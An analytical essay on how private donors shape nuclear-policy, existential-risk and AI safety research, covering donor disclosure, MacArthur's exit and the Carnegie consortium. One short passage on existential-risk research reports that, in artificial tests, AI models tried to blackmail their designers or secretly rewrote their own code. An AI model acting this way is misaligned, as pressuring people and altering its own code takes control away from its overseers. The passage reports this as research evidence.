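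Foundations and individuals often get more secrecy than companies do. The Brookings Institution does not allow companies or governments to give anonymously, but it decides case by case whether foundations and individuals can. Its *Honor Roll 2025 Fiscal Year* (2026) lists four anonymous donors in the three highest bands, who together gave at least $4 million. Quincy Institute researchers want Congress to pass a law that would make nonprofits name any company or government that gave them more than $10,000. The law would not require nonprofits to name foundations or wealthy individuals.

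*Do US think tanks have a financial disclosure problem?* (On Think Tanks, 2025) reports a survey in which 35% of North American think tanks disclosed their funding, compared with 67% in Asia and 58% in Africa. The exact shares are uncertain because think tanks chose whether to reply. Its author also helped write Quincy's report on the tracker. Some individuals have good reasons for privacy, as may think tanks that protect their donors under authoritarian governments, but American institutes can hardly blame their secrecy on unusual danger.

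Michael Hartmann, who spent almost twenty years on the staff of the conservative Bradley Foundation, told the Quincy Institute panel that American foundations usually ask applicants who else funds them. Some names reassured his colleagues, and others led them to ask more questions. He thought people who read a think tank's reports should also know who funds it, and should treat that as relevant to a report's credibility but not decisive.

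People who read a particular report may not see the think tank's annual donor list. In early 2023 CSIS published a study of shrinking American munitions stocks, with recommendations that would have increased military spending. CSIS names a report's funders only if they paid for that report. This study relied on general support, so it did not mention the defence companies among CSIS's donors. General operating support gives analysts more freedom, but under this rule it also makes donors harder to see.

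When an organisation says it refuses money from certain industries, outsiders largely have to trust it unless it discloses its donors. The Heritage Foundation told Quincy Institute staff that it had stopped taking defence industry money, but it does not publish its corporate donors. Human Rights Watch refuses money from the industries it investigates, but it leaves ten pages of donor information out of the public version of its annual report.

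An institute that refuses money from one interested party may still depend on another. RAND takes no money from firms whose main business is supplying the Pentagon, but the Pentagon is its largest client. The policy helps protect RAND's independence when its analysts compare two companies' missiles, but much less when they ask whether the Air Force needs either one.

A publication that refuses money from both weapons makers and governments that rely on deterrence avoids this problem, but it has fewer funders to turn to when a grant ends. It has to rely more on readers, individual donors and the few foundations interested in nuclear weapons. The largest of those foundations, MacArthur, has since left the field.

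## What happened when the largest nuclear funder left

The MacArthur Foundation became the largest private funder of work on nuclear weapons in 2016, when few other foundations could have replaced it. *Reclaiming Relevance* (Persbo and Seyle, 2025) cites a MacArthur vice president's count of the foundations that made grants in international security, which fell from 75 in 1984 to 55 in 1988 and 25 in 1994. MacArthur reviewed its nuclear programme in late 2020, announced in 2021 that it would leave, and spent three more years winding down. Its departure shows how much the field depended on one donor. Such dependence is a greater risk to individual organisations than to the field as a whole, because a field can lose a third of its money and recover, while an organisation with one large funder may have to close.

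### A bet on weapons material

In 2015 MacArthur began to concentrate its money on "Big Bets", large programmes with ambitious goals and a time limit. Its nuclear programme focused on highly enriched uranium and plutonium, the materials that make a nuclear explosion possible. Countries had cut their warheads from about 70,000 at the height of the Cold War to nearly 16,000, but they had kept enough material for tens of thousands more, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges*. The foundation wanted all countries to stop making these materials and get rid of their stocks.

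Under the plan, grantees would write policy proposals, brief officials and hold unofficial talks with experts from rival states. By 2025 this work would help stabilise the "nuclear regime", meaning the treaties, institutions and habits that limit nuclear weapons. Governments would then be ready to negotiate an agreement on weapons material by 2030. Gienapp, Chew and colleagues (2020), in *2020 Evaluation & Learning Synthesis*, count 228 grants to 88 organisations between October 2014 and June 2020, worth $100.8 million in total. Most went to American organisations.

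Donald Trump's election in 2016 made the plan much harder to carry out. In 2017 MacArthur's board put more money into protecting existing agreements, but kept the same methods and goals. The United States then left the nuclear agreement with Iran, the treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles and the Open Skies treaty, which let countries inspect one another's forces from the air.

### What the 2020 evaluation judged

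Gienapp and her colleagues worked for ORS Impact, a consultancy that MacArthur had hired. They interviewed grantees, officials and other experts, surveyed grantees and funders, and analysed what members of Congress said and did about nuclear weapons. They assessed whether progress so far gave a "line of sight" to the foundation's goals, meaning a clear likelihood of reaching them, and found none for a stable regime by 2025 or an agreement by 2030.

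The world's stocks of weapons material had hardly changed. Estimates of highly enriched uranium fell from 1,370 tonnes in 2015 to 1,315 in 2019, but each estimate could be off by about 130 tonnes. Plutonium rose from 505 tonnes to 520. Gienapp and colleagues attribute the change in uranium mainly to the United States and Russia disposing of material their armed forces did not need, and found no link to the grants. The number of nuclear-armed countries had not grown either, but Gienapp's team saw no way to credit MacArthur for that.

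The evaluators judged the research much more favourably. They said grantees had produced a "deep reservoir" of credible analysis, and connected it to several national decisions, including closing a South Carolina plant meant to turn plutonium into reactor fuel and funding research on whether American submarines could run on uranium unsuitable for bombs. But these judgements rest partly on what grantees said about their own work, and the evaluators acknowledged "the limits of our nuclear knowledge". Grading by specialists who didn't know who had written the studies would have provided better evidence of their quality.

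Chang, Kalionzes and Schlater of MacArthur's staff wrote in *Impactful Grantees and Political Conditions* that grantees were having a deep impact and that success was "only possible with the right political conditions". This is largely fair, since no think tank could have kept President Trump in the Iran agreement. But MacArthur's plan required several mutually hostile governments to cooperate, and its board knew by 2017 that they were becoming less willing to. The foundation kept the same goals and deadlines, so it bears some of the blame for missing them.

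The evaluators also found faults that had little to do with Trump. MacArthur had funded work on so many subjects that the evaluators struggled to see how the results would together lead to an agreement. Its grantees could reach senior officials but seldom the ministers and heads of state who decide nuclear policy. The foundation had assumed that campaigns to build public pressure on those leaders would be costly and uncertain, so it funded none.

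Many grantees knew little about the foundation's strategy when they received their grants. The evaluators considered this a weakness, and it was one for a foundation pursuing a particular goal. But it is mildly reassuring about the research's independence, since researchers who don't know what their funder is trying to prove can't easily adjust their findings to suit it.

The evaluators mainly assessed MacArthur's strategy, by comparing the state of the world with the foundation's goals. To assess the research, they would have had to compare the state of the world with what it would have been if nobody had made the grants. Suppose a channel for talks that MacArthur funded had reduced the chance of a nuclear war by a tenth. The evaluators would still have found no clear path to an agreement by 2030.

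The MacArthur Foundation accepted this limit, writing that the evaluation did not assess the wider nuclear field or grantees' work in general, and that applying the findings more broadly would be "a misuse". Yet Valerie Chang, who led the nuclear team, cited the finding of a missing line of sight when she explained the foundation's exit to Inside Philanthropy. That finding was a good reason to drop the plan for weapons material. To justify leaving the field, MacArthur also needed to believe it could do more good elsewhere, which the evaluators had not studied.

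MacArthur had also gained a new president in 2019, and the director of its nuclear programme had left in 2020 to run the Ploughshares Fund. The foundation had always intended its Big Bets to end, and Inside Philanthropy's *After More Than $1 Billion in Funding, MacArthur’s Big Bets* describes it winding down the others as well, but it ended the nuclear one earlier than planned. The early exit fits the prediction that a donor who answers to nobody will change subjects when its leaders change, whether or not the danger has changed. Russia invaded Ukraine the year after MacArthur announced its exit, but the foundation kept to its timetable.

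### The last $30 million

The MacArthur Foundation spent about $30 million on a final nuclear programme, the Capstone. The foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) draws on 62 interviews with 68 people, held between December 2022 and July 2024. Of these interviews, 32 were with grantees and 30 with outside experts and funders. The evaluation rates progress in four areas, which together received nearly $26 million.

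| Aim | Grants | Grantees | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring new people and organisations into the field | $5.5 million | 13 | Mixed |
| Challenge deterrence theory | $4.3 million | 5 | Some |
| Reduce the security risks of expanding nuclear power | $3.1 million | 5 | Some |
| Support the field's anchor organisations | $12.8 million | 10 | Good |

The scale ran from "no progress" through "some" and "mixed" to "good", so "mixed" was a better mark than "some".

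The ten anchor organisations give the most direct evidence of dependence. All of them tried to raise money, and nearly half found some to replace MacArthur's, although the evaluators counted any amount as replacement. The others had found none, despite years of warning and flexible grants that they could spend on fundraising. Most of the ten, including some with new donors, doubted that they could go on working as before. "Good progress" is a reasonable mark for their efforts, but these results show that they depended heavily on MacArthur. The interviews ended in July 2024, too early to show which organisations would survive.

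MacArthur's exit also hurt the attempt to bring in new people. The foundation was paying to recruit them into organisations that were about to lose its funding. Grantees ran 63 policies or practices meant to make the field more diverse, including 33 they started during the Capstone, and some newcomers found permanent jobs. But a few grantees noticed that women and people of colour who had recently joined were the first to leave, because of limited funding and poor working conditions.

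Grantees and experts said that deterrence theory had "not fundamentally changed". This is unsurprising, since $4.3 million and two years are very little for revising an idea that nuclear-armed governments have relied on for decades. Grantees had built a more varied network of scholars and were still writing when the evaluation ended. More people in government seemed willing to discuss the subject, but opinions had become more polarised, and American policy was moving towards a larger arsenal. MacArthur had steered Reppy and Kelleher away from disarmament in 2015, and it made challenging deterrence one of its main aims only after it had decided to leave the field.

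The work on nuclear power ran into distrust between two groups of experts. Those who wanted more reactors thought the benefits outweighed the danger that more countries would get nuclear weapons, while security experts worried about the new reactor designs. Many environmental donors still opposed nuclear power altogether, so these grantees had few other potential funders.

MacArthur's staff told the evaluators that a foundation should have a concrete exit plan from the start and be clear about that plan. Ford did something similar in the 1970s when it gave endowments to Harvard and Cornell. MacArthur's last grants were more flexible than most, but they still ran out.

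### How much money the field lost

Candid and the Peace and Security Funders Group's *Peace and Security Funding Index* is the main record of what private donors give. It covers 24 subjects, including nuclear weapons. In one edition, all 24 together received 1.2% of nearly $33 billion in foundation grants, or roughly $400 million. The forecasting question *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues* lists the yearly nuclear totals from the Index's online map.

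| Year | Private funding for nuclear issues |
|---|---|
| 2016 | $45.9 million |
| 2017 | $72.9 million |
| 2018 | $83.7 million |
| 2019 | $49.8 million |
| 2020 | $33.5 million |
| 2021 | $27.2 million |

These figures are imprecise because donors report their own grants and the Index leaves out anonymous donors. The figures were copied in about 2022, so late reports may since have raised the totals for the last years. Still, the decline began after 2018, when MacArthur was giving generously, so its exit cannot explain all of the decline. By 2021 the total was close to the $30 million a year that GiveWell's *Nuclear Security* had estimated for large American foundations in the previous decade.

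Alexandra Toma, who had worked for the Peace and Security Funders Group, used the same data to estimate the loss in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (2022). She put private funding at about $47 million a year and MacArthur's part at $15 million, or nearly a third. The share depends heavily on the year, since $15 million would have been 18% of the Index's total in 2018 and 45% in 2020.

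Gienapp and colleagues' estimate of MacArthur's annual giving is higher than Toma's, probably because they averaged the same grants over a shorter period. They counted $100.8 million over five and three-quarter years, or $17.5 million a year. Toma averaged over the seven calendar years from 2014 to 2020, which would bring the same total to $14.4 million a year.

Toma expected the field's funding to fall by only about $5 million a year after 2023. MacArthur's $15 million a year would end, but Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors and runs its own funds, expected to start giving about $10 million a year. The $5 million figure assumes that Longview gave as much as it expected to and that no other funder left. MacArthur's grantees lost the full $15 million, less whatever Longview gave them.

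Toma called MacArthur a "keystone" because it supported several organisations that had few other large donors. An organisation that received $500,000 a year from MacArthur and nothing from Longview would be $500,000 short, even if the gap across the whole field was small. A fund belonging to Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, helped pay for Toma's report, which urged donors to enter the field. A larger gap would have strengthened that appeal, which makes the low figure more credible.

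Toma also had "very high confidence" that MacArthur's exit would cause a massive and perhaps irreversible brain drain. The 2024 evaluation mentions people leaving but does not count them, so this forecast remains unproven. MacArthur's departure changed the balance among donors, because when foundations give less and governments and weapons companies give the same amount, think tanks get a larger share of their income from funders with a stake in nuclear weapons.

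### Twelve awards from nearly 500 applications

In April 2025 the Carnegie Corporation of New York, now called the Andrew Carnegie Foundation, announced a joint fund, the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers, with Longview, Founders Pledge, PAX sapiens and an anonymous donor. The fund had $10.2 million to spend over two years, according to Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks*. PAX sapiens is a peacebuilding organisation with its own nuclear research programme, which Persbo directs.

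That comes to $5.1 million a year, almost exactly the gap Toma had predicted. The consortium added some new money but did not close that gap, because some of its funding would probably have gone to nuclear research anyway. Carnegie was already one of the field's largest donors, and Toma's $5 million estimate already accounted for Longview's money.

The Carnegie Corporation of New York counted nearly 500 applications to the first call for proposals. *Call for proposals to reduce nuclear risks* (2026), published by the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish foundation that joined later, gives the number as more than 500. In January 2026 Carnegie announced 12 awards, so about 2.4% of applications succeeded. The awards totaled $5.44 million and averaged $453,000. Axios had reported that grants would probably be at least $500,000, but nine of the twelve were smaller.

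Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* says that the winners came from more than $68 million in promising proposals. The consortium therefore funded about 8%, by value, of the work it thought promising. If those proposals were on average as large as the winning ones, there were about 150 of them, and roughly 138 got nothing. Longview was appealing for donations, so it had a reason to describe the proposals generously. Still, the $68 million figure suggests that money was scarcer than new ideas, and it is hard to reconcile with Persbo and Seyle's complaint, a few months before the awards were due, that the field had produced relatively few new ideas.

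Judging by their titles, the twelve projects fall into four groups of three, though some could belong to more than one.

| Topic | Recipients | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence and escalation | Atlantic Council, Center for a New American Security, New America | $1.65 million |
| Nuclear risks in space | Council on Strategic Risks, Foreign Policy Research Institute, MIT | $1.36 million |
| Contacts between rival states | Carnegie Endowment, Inter Mediate, Perry World House | $1.02 million |
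| Models and estimates | Search for Common Ground, University of Wisconsin–Madison, Verification Research, Training and Information Centre | $1.41 million |

The space awards followed American warnings in 2024 that Russia might be developing a nuclear weapon to put in orbit. Two of the projects concern the Outer Space Treaty, which forbids such weapons in orbit. The danger is real, but it had already made headlines, so the projects are weak evidence that foundations find problems before officials do. MIT's study of how to verify the treaty is a better example, since governments may need a method long before they agree to use it.

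None of the titles mentions nuclear abolition or disarmament. Craig and Ruzicka's theory predicts this, but twelve awards are too few to prove much. If 10 of 500 applicants had proposed work on abolition and the consortium had drawn the winners at random, it would have chosen none of the ten about 78% of the time. If 100 had proposed such work, the chance of choosing none would have been only about 7%, and the result would look much more like a preference. The consortium published an analysis of who applied, what they proposed and how it chose the winners, but the rejected proposals themselves would be better evidence.

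The rules for applicants are better evidence of what the members want. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Call for Proposals* (2025) listed disarmament, arms control and nonproliferation together as one of five subjects. The word "disarmament" does not appear in its *Second Call for Proposals* (2026), which calls for work on escalation, monitoring, and the institutions and experts that manage nuclear risks. Applicants must name the people they hope to influence and describe their access to them. The consortium gives low priority to general public campaigns and to academic publishing without a plan for getting the results used.

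A foundation that has seen reports go unused has good reason to ask for such a plan, but the requirement favours researchers whose ideas some official is already willing to hear. A historian who thinks deterrence is a mistake may find nobody in a defence ministry to name. The requirement also repeats a weakness of MacArthur's programme, since Gienapp and colleagues had advised the foundation to consider building public support in addition to working with officials.

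Longview's own nuclear fund likewise gives first priority to "future-proofing nuclear deterrence", which means studying how new technologies such as space weapons and AI-assisted targeting could make a crisis more dangerous. It also funds research on arms control after New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, which expired in February 2026, and welcomes proposals on the effects of nuclear war. Much of this work could be useful to people who want to abolish nuclear weapons. But MacArthur had used some of its last grants to challenge deterrence theory, while most of the new money goes to managing a world that still relies on deterrence.

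### What pooled money does for independence

Private donors had pooled money for nuclear work before. MacArthur and Carnegie were among the founders of N Square, a network that tried to bring new methods and people into the field. *After Eight*, N Square's report on its results, says the network never expected to have a "directly attributable impact" on disarmament or the spread of weapons. The consortium asks applicants for a more definite link between their work and a lower risk of war.

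One application to the consortium reaches several donors. Each member decides separately and signs its own grant agreement, so a project doesn't need everyone's approval. A member can also contact an applicant the group has turned down. Eleven of the twelve winners have at least two funders, so they may be able to carry on if one withdraws. These arrangements protect researchers from a single donor's displeasure better than MacArthur's grants protected organisations that had no other large supporter.

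Pooling helps less if the donors think alike. If four foundations each accepted 10% of proposals and judged independently, the chance that at least one would accept a given proposal would be 34%. If they always agreed, the chance would be 10%, because the others would reject any proposal that one of them rejected.

The consortium is probably somewhere between these extremes. Its members read the same short applications and use the same criteria. Carl Robichaud, who directs Longview's nuclear programme, previously led Carnegie's nuclear grant-making for more than a decade. Longview supported ten of the twelve projects and Carnegie eight, including six that both supported. PAX sapiens paid towards five and Founders Pledge towards one. Applicants could succeed without Longview's support, but only two did.

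Pooling also does little to replace the kind of money MacArthur withdrew. Anchor organisations lost general operating support, but the consortium offers project grants for up to two years, or three for large grants in the second round. It also caps spending on rent, accounting and other running costs, at 15% in that round. If the 15% is calculated on a project's direct costs, an average award of $453,000 includes at most about $59,000 for running costs.

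The field also remains vulnerable to decisions at one large foundation, Carnegie. In 2026 Carnegie appointed a new head of its international programme, which has a budget of more than $70 million a year, according to The NonProfit Times' *Tepperman New VP At Carnegie Corporation*. A modest change in his priorities could add more to nuclear research than the whole consortium spends, or remove much of what Carnegie already gives. The consortium expected to announce its second set of awards in late autumn or winter 2026.

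Its greatest weakness is disclosure. Ten of the twelve awards, the same ten that Longview supported, list "Other Funder(s)" without naming them. The unnamed money may therefore come from people who give through Longview or alongside it, but the list doesn't confirm this. It also doesn't show how much each member paid, so an unnamed donor could be a project's largest supporter. The recipients may know who these donors are, but someone reading MIT's study of how to verify the Outer Space Treaty will know only that Carnegie and Longview helped pay for it, not whether another funder has an interest in satellites or weapons.

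## Existential risk research: its donors, institutes and choice of questions

Longview Philanthropy, a member of the nuclear consortium, also runs a fund for AI safety, where private money is now much more plentiful, though this is recent. *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2014), by staff of Open Philanthropy, which became the field's largest donor, lists seven organisations that worked on such risks in general. Together they had a few million dollars a year, and the two largest had about $1.1 million each.

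Universities and governments had offered little support for the study of human extinction. Academic funders prefer research that has prestige, a track record and a clear target and fits within one discipline, and this research had none of these advantages. It also gave companies nothing to sell. Campos and Schiff describe how a few donors filled the gap for AI in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*. They say little about other hazards and get at least one date wrong, so the institutes' own records are a useful check.

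### Five institutes and their donors

The oldest of the five is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for AI. He first wanted to speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that is more capable than humans at any cognitive task. In 2005 MIRI began to work on the dangers instead, after its staff realised that such an AI might wipe out humanity. The technology investor Peter Thiel became its lead donor. MIRI's researchers worked mainly on the theory of alignment, the problem of giving an AI goals that stay compatible with human values.

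Sandberg (2024), one of the first researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), dates its founding to 2005 in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*. Campos and Schiff mistakenly give 2003, perhaps because the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, which shared offices with FHI for years, opened that year.

FHI, directed by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, owed its existence to James Martin, an IT entrepreneur. Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005, the largest gift the university had then received, and a small part of it paid for a few researchers for three years. Bostrom had made his case to the university's fundraisers. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* repeats a story that Bostrom sat next to Martin at a donors' dinner, though the details are hazy.

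Martin's money was not enough, so FHI also took a European Union grant to study the ethics of human enhancement. Sandberg says that he and his colleagues delivered what the grant required while protecting time for the questions they cared about. With three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, FHI produced 40 journal papers between November 2005 and July 2007, but it did some of that work mainly to bring in money. Sandberg quotes a comment in which someone at the institute complained of having to "chase academic funding pots". The commenter was also appealing to private donors, so had a reason to make public grants sound restrictive.

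In 2009 Bostrom started a book on existential risk, and the chapter on AI kept growing. FHI hired technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. In 2014 Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a bestseller about AI far more capable than people. Elon Musk praised the book and soon donated to FHI.

The philosopher Huw Price, the cosmologist Martin Rees and the software entrepreneur Jaan Tallinn founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge in 2012. A year later it had one employee and was applying for grants. The Templeton World Charity Foundation funded a CSER project called *Managing Extreme Technological Risk*. By June 2022 CSER had also received over $200,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk*. Its researchers study biological, environmental and AI risks. On its *Support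 us* page, CSER says it influenced the papal encyclical on climate change, but the page is an appeal for donations and so not the best source for an impartial judgement.

Seth Baum and colleagues founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a small group that looks for precautions that work against many different hazards. Larger grain stores, for example, would help after an asteroid impact, a volcanic eruption or a nuclear war. Baum told Open Philanthropy in 2013 that grain stores and bunkers were probably a better use of money than putting more people in space, at least for the next few decades.

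The Future of Life Institute, which the MIT professor Max Tegmark helped to found, received $10 million from Elon Musk in 2015, soon after it started. It later launched a $25 million programme on AI safety with support from Vitalik Buterin, who invented the cryptocurrency Ether. It has paid for research, held conferences for academics and companies, and campaigned in public. In 2023 it published an open letter calling for a pause in advanced AI development.

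### How Oxford closed its institute

By 2020 money was no longer FHI's main problem. Donors admired its work on catastrophic risks, but it had outgrown the philosophy faculty that housed it. That year the faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising, and in late 2023 it decided not to renew the institute's remaining contracts, according to a closing statement in 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI ‘Existential Risk’ Research Shuts Down*. FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

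Its members blamed bureaucracy. They invented a unit of administrative work, "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing the 308 emails it had taken to get one small grant into their account. In 2020 a donor offered to pay for a larger COVID-19 forecasting project. The university could not easily accept the money, partly because it would have paid for outside software engineers, and the project did not expand.

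FHI was also difficult for the university to work with. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former member, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". In his 2021 resignation letter, Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its scholars' programme, criticised Bostrom for putting his own research ahead of relations with the university. Oxford gave Ough only a general statement, so there is little detail on its side. The magazine that published Ough's article receives money from Open Philanthropy, FHI's biggest donor.

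FHI asked Open Philanthropy to press Oxford's vice-chancellor for more autonomy, and staff told Ough that the request was badly received. As at Cornell, the university had more power over the researchers' future than the donor did. But private money may also have made the break with Oxford more likely. The faculty valued papers in prestigious journals, and FHI had less need to write them as it attracted funding with fewer obligations. That funding let its researchers choose their questions, but it also let them neglect the people who could close the institute.

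### What donors give now

Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, founded Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. It began a programme on AI risk in 2016 and soon became the field's main funder. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) gives an incomplete list of the field's donors, with Open Philanthropy's totals up to December 2021.

| Donor | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
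| Open Philanthropy | Potential risks from AI | $196 million |
| Open Philanthropy | Biosecurity and pandemics | $99 million |
| Open Philanthropy | Global catastrophic risks | Over $37 million |
| Vitalik Buterin | Future of Life Institute's AI programme | Part or all of $25 million |
| Elon Musk | Future of Life Institute | $10 million |

Not all of this money paid for research on extinction. Open Philanthropy gave $55 million, nearly four times what it had given FHI, to set up the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University that compiles data on AI and computer chips for policymakers.

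The most recent estimate of funding for the whole field has to be derived from a comparison with climate work. Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) says donors gave $9–15 billion to climate work in 2023, about twenty times what they gave to AI safety and security in 2024. That implies $450–750 million for AI safety and security, at least sixteen times what private donors gave to nuclear issues in 2021.

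Open Philanthropy calls its share of this money "concentrated" but publishes no percentage. Its AI grants totaled $196 million by the end of 2021 and $330 million by some point in 2023, or roughly $70–130 million a year. At that rate, its share of the 2024 total would be between 9% and 30%. Its actual share could well be higher, because its giving may have risen since and the 2024 total is only a rough estimate.

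Open Philanthropy's share of funding matters most for individual organisations. Many of its leading grantees want less than half their income to come from any one source. An organisation near that limit can take another dollar from Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy's main funding partner, only if somebody else also gives about a dollar. The limit protects grantees from depending on a single donor, but an organisation with no second donor gets less from the first.

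### Studying disasters that have never happened

State research usually starts from one hazard. A health agency studies epidemics and a defence ministry studies war, and neither has much reason to ask which is more likely to end civilisation. *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković, covers asteroids, nuclear war and advanced nanotechnology together. Comparing such hazards requires estimating how likely each one is, and there are no past cases of human extinction to count.

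Researchers can use fossils to make a very rough estimate of the extinction risk from natural hazards. The Earth has had five mass extinctions in about 540 million years, or about one every 100 million years, which suggests a chance of about one in a million per century. Open Philanthropy, which made this calculation in 2014, thought the true figure for humans could be ten or a hundred times higher or lower.

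Humanity's survival so far provides another check on the risk from natural hazards. People have existed for at least 2,000 centuries. If natural hazards had a 1% chance of wiping them out in each century, the chance of surviving this long would be 0.99 to the power of 2,000, or about two in a billion. With a 0.1% chance per century, it would be about 14%. A 1% risk per century is therefore very unlikely, but a 0.1% risk remains plausible. Even this argument has a weakness, because only survivors can look back, and they would find no past extinction however lucky they had been.

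Neither method works for engineered viruses or advanced AI, which have no comparable record. Bostrom argued that most existential risk in the coming century probably comes from technologies like these. Officials have sometimes had to estimate the risk anyway. In 2006 the Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, assumed that humanity had a one in 1,000 chance of extinction each year. That is about 9.5% a century, and it makes survival for a million years practically impossible. Carl Shulman of FHI expected civilisation to last that long because he thought the annual risk would fall as violence declined and people spread into space. Disagreements this large are normal when the only evidence is an argument about future trends.

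Forecasts and surveys can at least show what informed people think. In a recent survey, biology experts and forecasters with good track records estimated that the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic would rise fivefold by 2028 if an AI system matched top virologists on certain troubleshooting tests. Within months, AI models had reached some of those abilities. The survey gave officials a warning sign to watch for, although passing a test doesn't establish how much a model would help someone in a laboratory.

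Researchers can also test existing AI models for early versions of the behaviour they fear. In artificial tests, models have tried to blackmail their designers or secretly rewritten their own code. Outsiders can repeat these tests, which makes them better evidence than thought experiments, but researchers must still argue that more capable systems would behave the same way outside the laboratory.

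Shulman pointed out that people who think a risk is large are more likely to write about it, so a donor who reads all the published estimates will get a more alarming picture than one who could ask every qualified scientist. Estimates also often leave out the probability of extinction. Astronomers have calculated the chance of an asteroid impact, but rarely the chance that it would kill everyone.

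Funders of existential risk research get little feedback from events. The private seismologists who measured Soviet tests could eventually compare their methods with yields that Russia announced, but nobody will ever be able to check a forecast of extinction this way. Campos and Schiff give the example of Lightcone Infrastructure, an organisation in the field that closed one of its main programmes because it could not tell whether the work had done good or harm, and worried that it might have sped up the development of dangerous AI. When success and failure look the same for decades, a donor's initial beliefs have more influence on who gets money and are less likely to be corrected.

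### The charge of a narrow philosophy

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp worked at FHI and CSER, two of the main institutes for existential risk research, when they published *Democratising Risk*, a critique of the field. They argue that the field's most influential work follows a "techno-utopian approach" with three parts. Transhumanism is the belief that people should explore ways of becoming more than human. Total utilitarianism is the view that the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being, however many people share it. Strong longtermism holds that in some situations the effects on the distant future should decide what people do now.

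These beliefs affect which disasters look important. Cremer and Kemp cite an estimate that 10^16 people could live in the future even if humanity never leaves the Earth. Cutting the chance of extinction by one in a billion would then be worth ten million lives on average, more than almost any programme that helps people alive today. Bostrom's definition of existential risk also includes a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity". A billion years of fair and sustainable life without major new technology would therefore count as an existential catastrophe, as would extinction through nuclear war.

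Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people share this view. Fewer than a quarter of philosophers in one survey were consequentialists, a group that includes utilitarians. Cremer and Kemp also found that Bostrom's two founding papers had 1,046 citations between them, compared with 24 for a paper that proposed another way of classifying the risks. The papers' ages weaken this comparison, since the less cited paper was only three years old and one of Bostrom's was nineteen.

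People don't need to be utilitarians to oppose human extinction. A 1% chance of it this century would amount to 80 million expected deaths among the eight billion people alive today. Cremer and Kemp accept this, and propose that researchers study extinction separately from the question of which futures are best.

The philosophy makes more difference to how donors divide their money. To someone who cares mainly about the living, a war that killed 99% of people would be nearly as bad as one that killed everyone. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought killing the last 1% would be far worse than killing the other 99%, because it would also prevent all future generations. A donor who agrees with Parfit has a reason to fund work on AI, which might kill everyone, rather than work on nuclear war, which might well leave survivors. This could help explain why AI safety gets so much more private money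 than work on nuclear weapons does, though donors may simply think that an AI disaster is more likely or that governments are doing less about it.

Cremer and Kemp also complained that the field preferred research on safe AGI to delaying or stopping its development. They cited *The Precipice* (2020), in which Toby Ord of FHI put the chance of an existential catastrophe at one in six and ranked AI as the largest danger of the next hundred years. Ord nonetheless recommended more research on aligned AGI. This criticism applies less well now, since the Future of Life Institute and Yudkowsky were both calling for a pause two years after Cremer and Kemp made it.

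Cremer's post *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics* (2021) gives a more troubling account of how colleagues received the paper. EA is effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Cremer says she and her co-author wrote 28 versions and consulted more than 20 reviewers, some of whom tried to stop publication. She says senior scholars told them privately that they and their institutes could lose money from funders such as Open Philanthropy if they criticised leading figures. She added, "We don't know if these concerns are warranted."

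Several grant-makers replied in the comments on her post. One wrote that the paper would not be a black mark in any decision he made, another wrote that whoever had given the warning "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy", and others offered to pay for more criticism. These replies are reassuring, but they don't remove the fear that Cremer described, and most researchers will never test whether it is justified.

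Other readers thought the paper was weak. One complained that it covered too much, asserted more than it argued and did not say how a democratic process could include future generations. This reader also thought funders should eventually stop paying people who keep making bad arguments. That rule is reasonable for any funder but awkward in a field where the funder already has a view about which arguments are bad.

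A later version of *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) appeared in an academic anthology on existential risk. It did not soften the criticism, and said that the dominant approach suited elites who themselves contribute to existential risk. The field could therefore publish its critics, but it's much harder to know how many others decided not to write. Cremer says that many people thanked her privately for saying what they would not dare to.

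### Biosecurity and the most extreme cases

When the large donors arrived, AI safety was almost a new subject, but biosecurity already had experts, journals and official advisers. One of those experts, Filippa Lentzos, teaches at King's College London and sits on a World Health Organization advisory group, according to Think Global Health's *Filippa Lentzos*.

In 2019 Lentzos warned that Open Philanthropy's money was shifting biosecurity towards global catastrophes, such as an engineered pandemic that could threaten civilisation. She thought these were among the least likely biological dangers, a category that also includes natural outbreaks, laboratory accidents and careless research. Large grants were occupying many of the field's experienced researchers, leaving them less time for the other dangers. She also objected that the foundation had become powerful in international policy before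 scholars had examined its effects, and that it was not accountable to governments.

Her argument about likelihood does not settle the matter, because a rare event can kill more people on average than common ones. Suppose that ordinary outbreaks killed an average of 100,000 people a year, and that an engineered pandemic had a one in 10,000 annual chance of killing two billion. The pandemic would account for an average of 200,000 deaths a year, twice as many as the outbreaks. But this result depends on the assumed probability. At one in a million, the outbreaks would kill fifty times as many people on average as the pandemic. Lentzos had argued for years that terrorists lacked both the skill and the motive to make such weapons, so she would choose a much lower probability than Open Philanthropy's staff.

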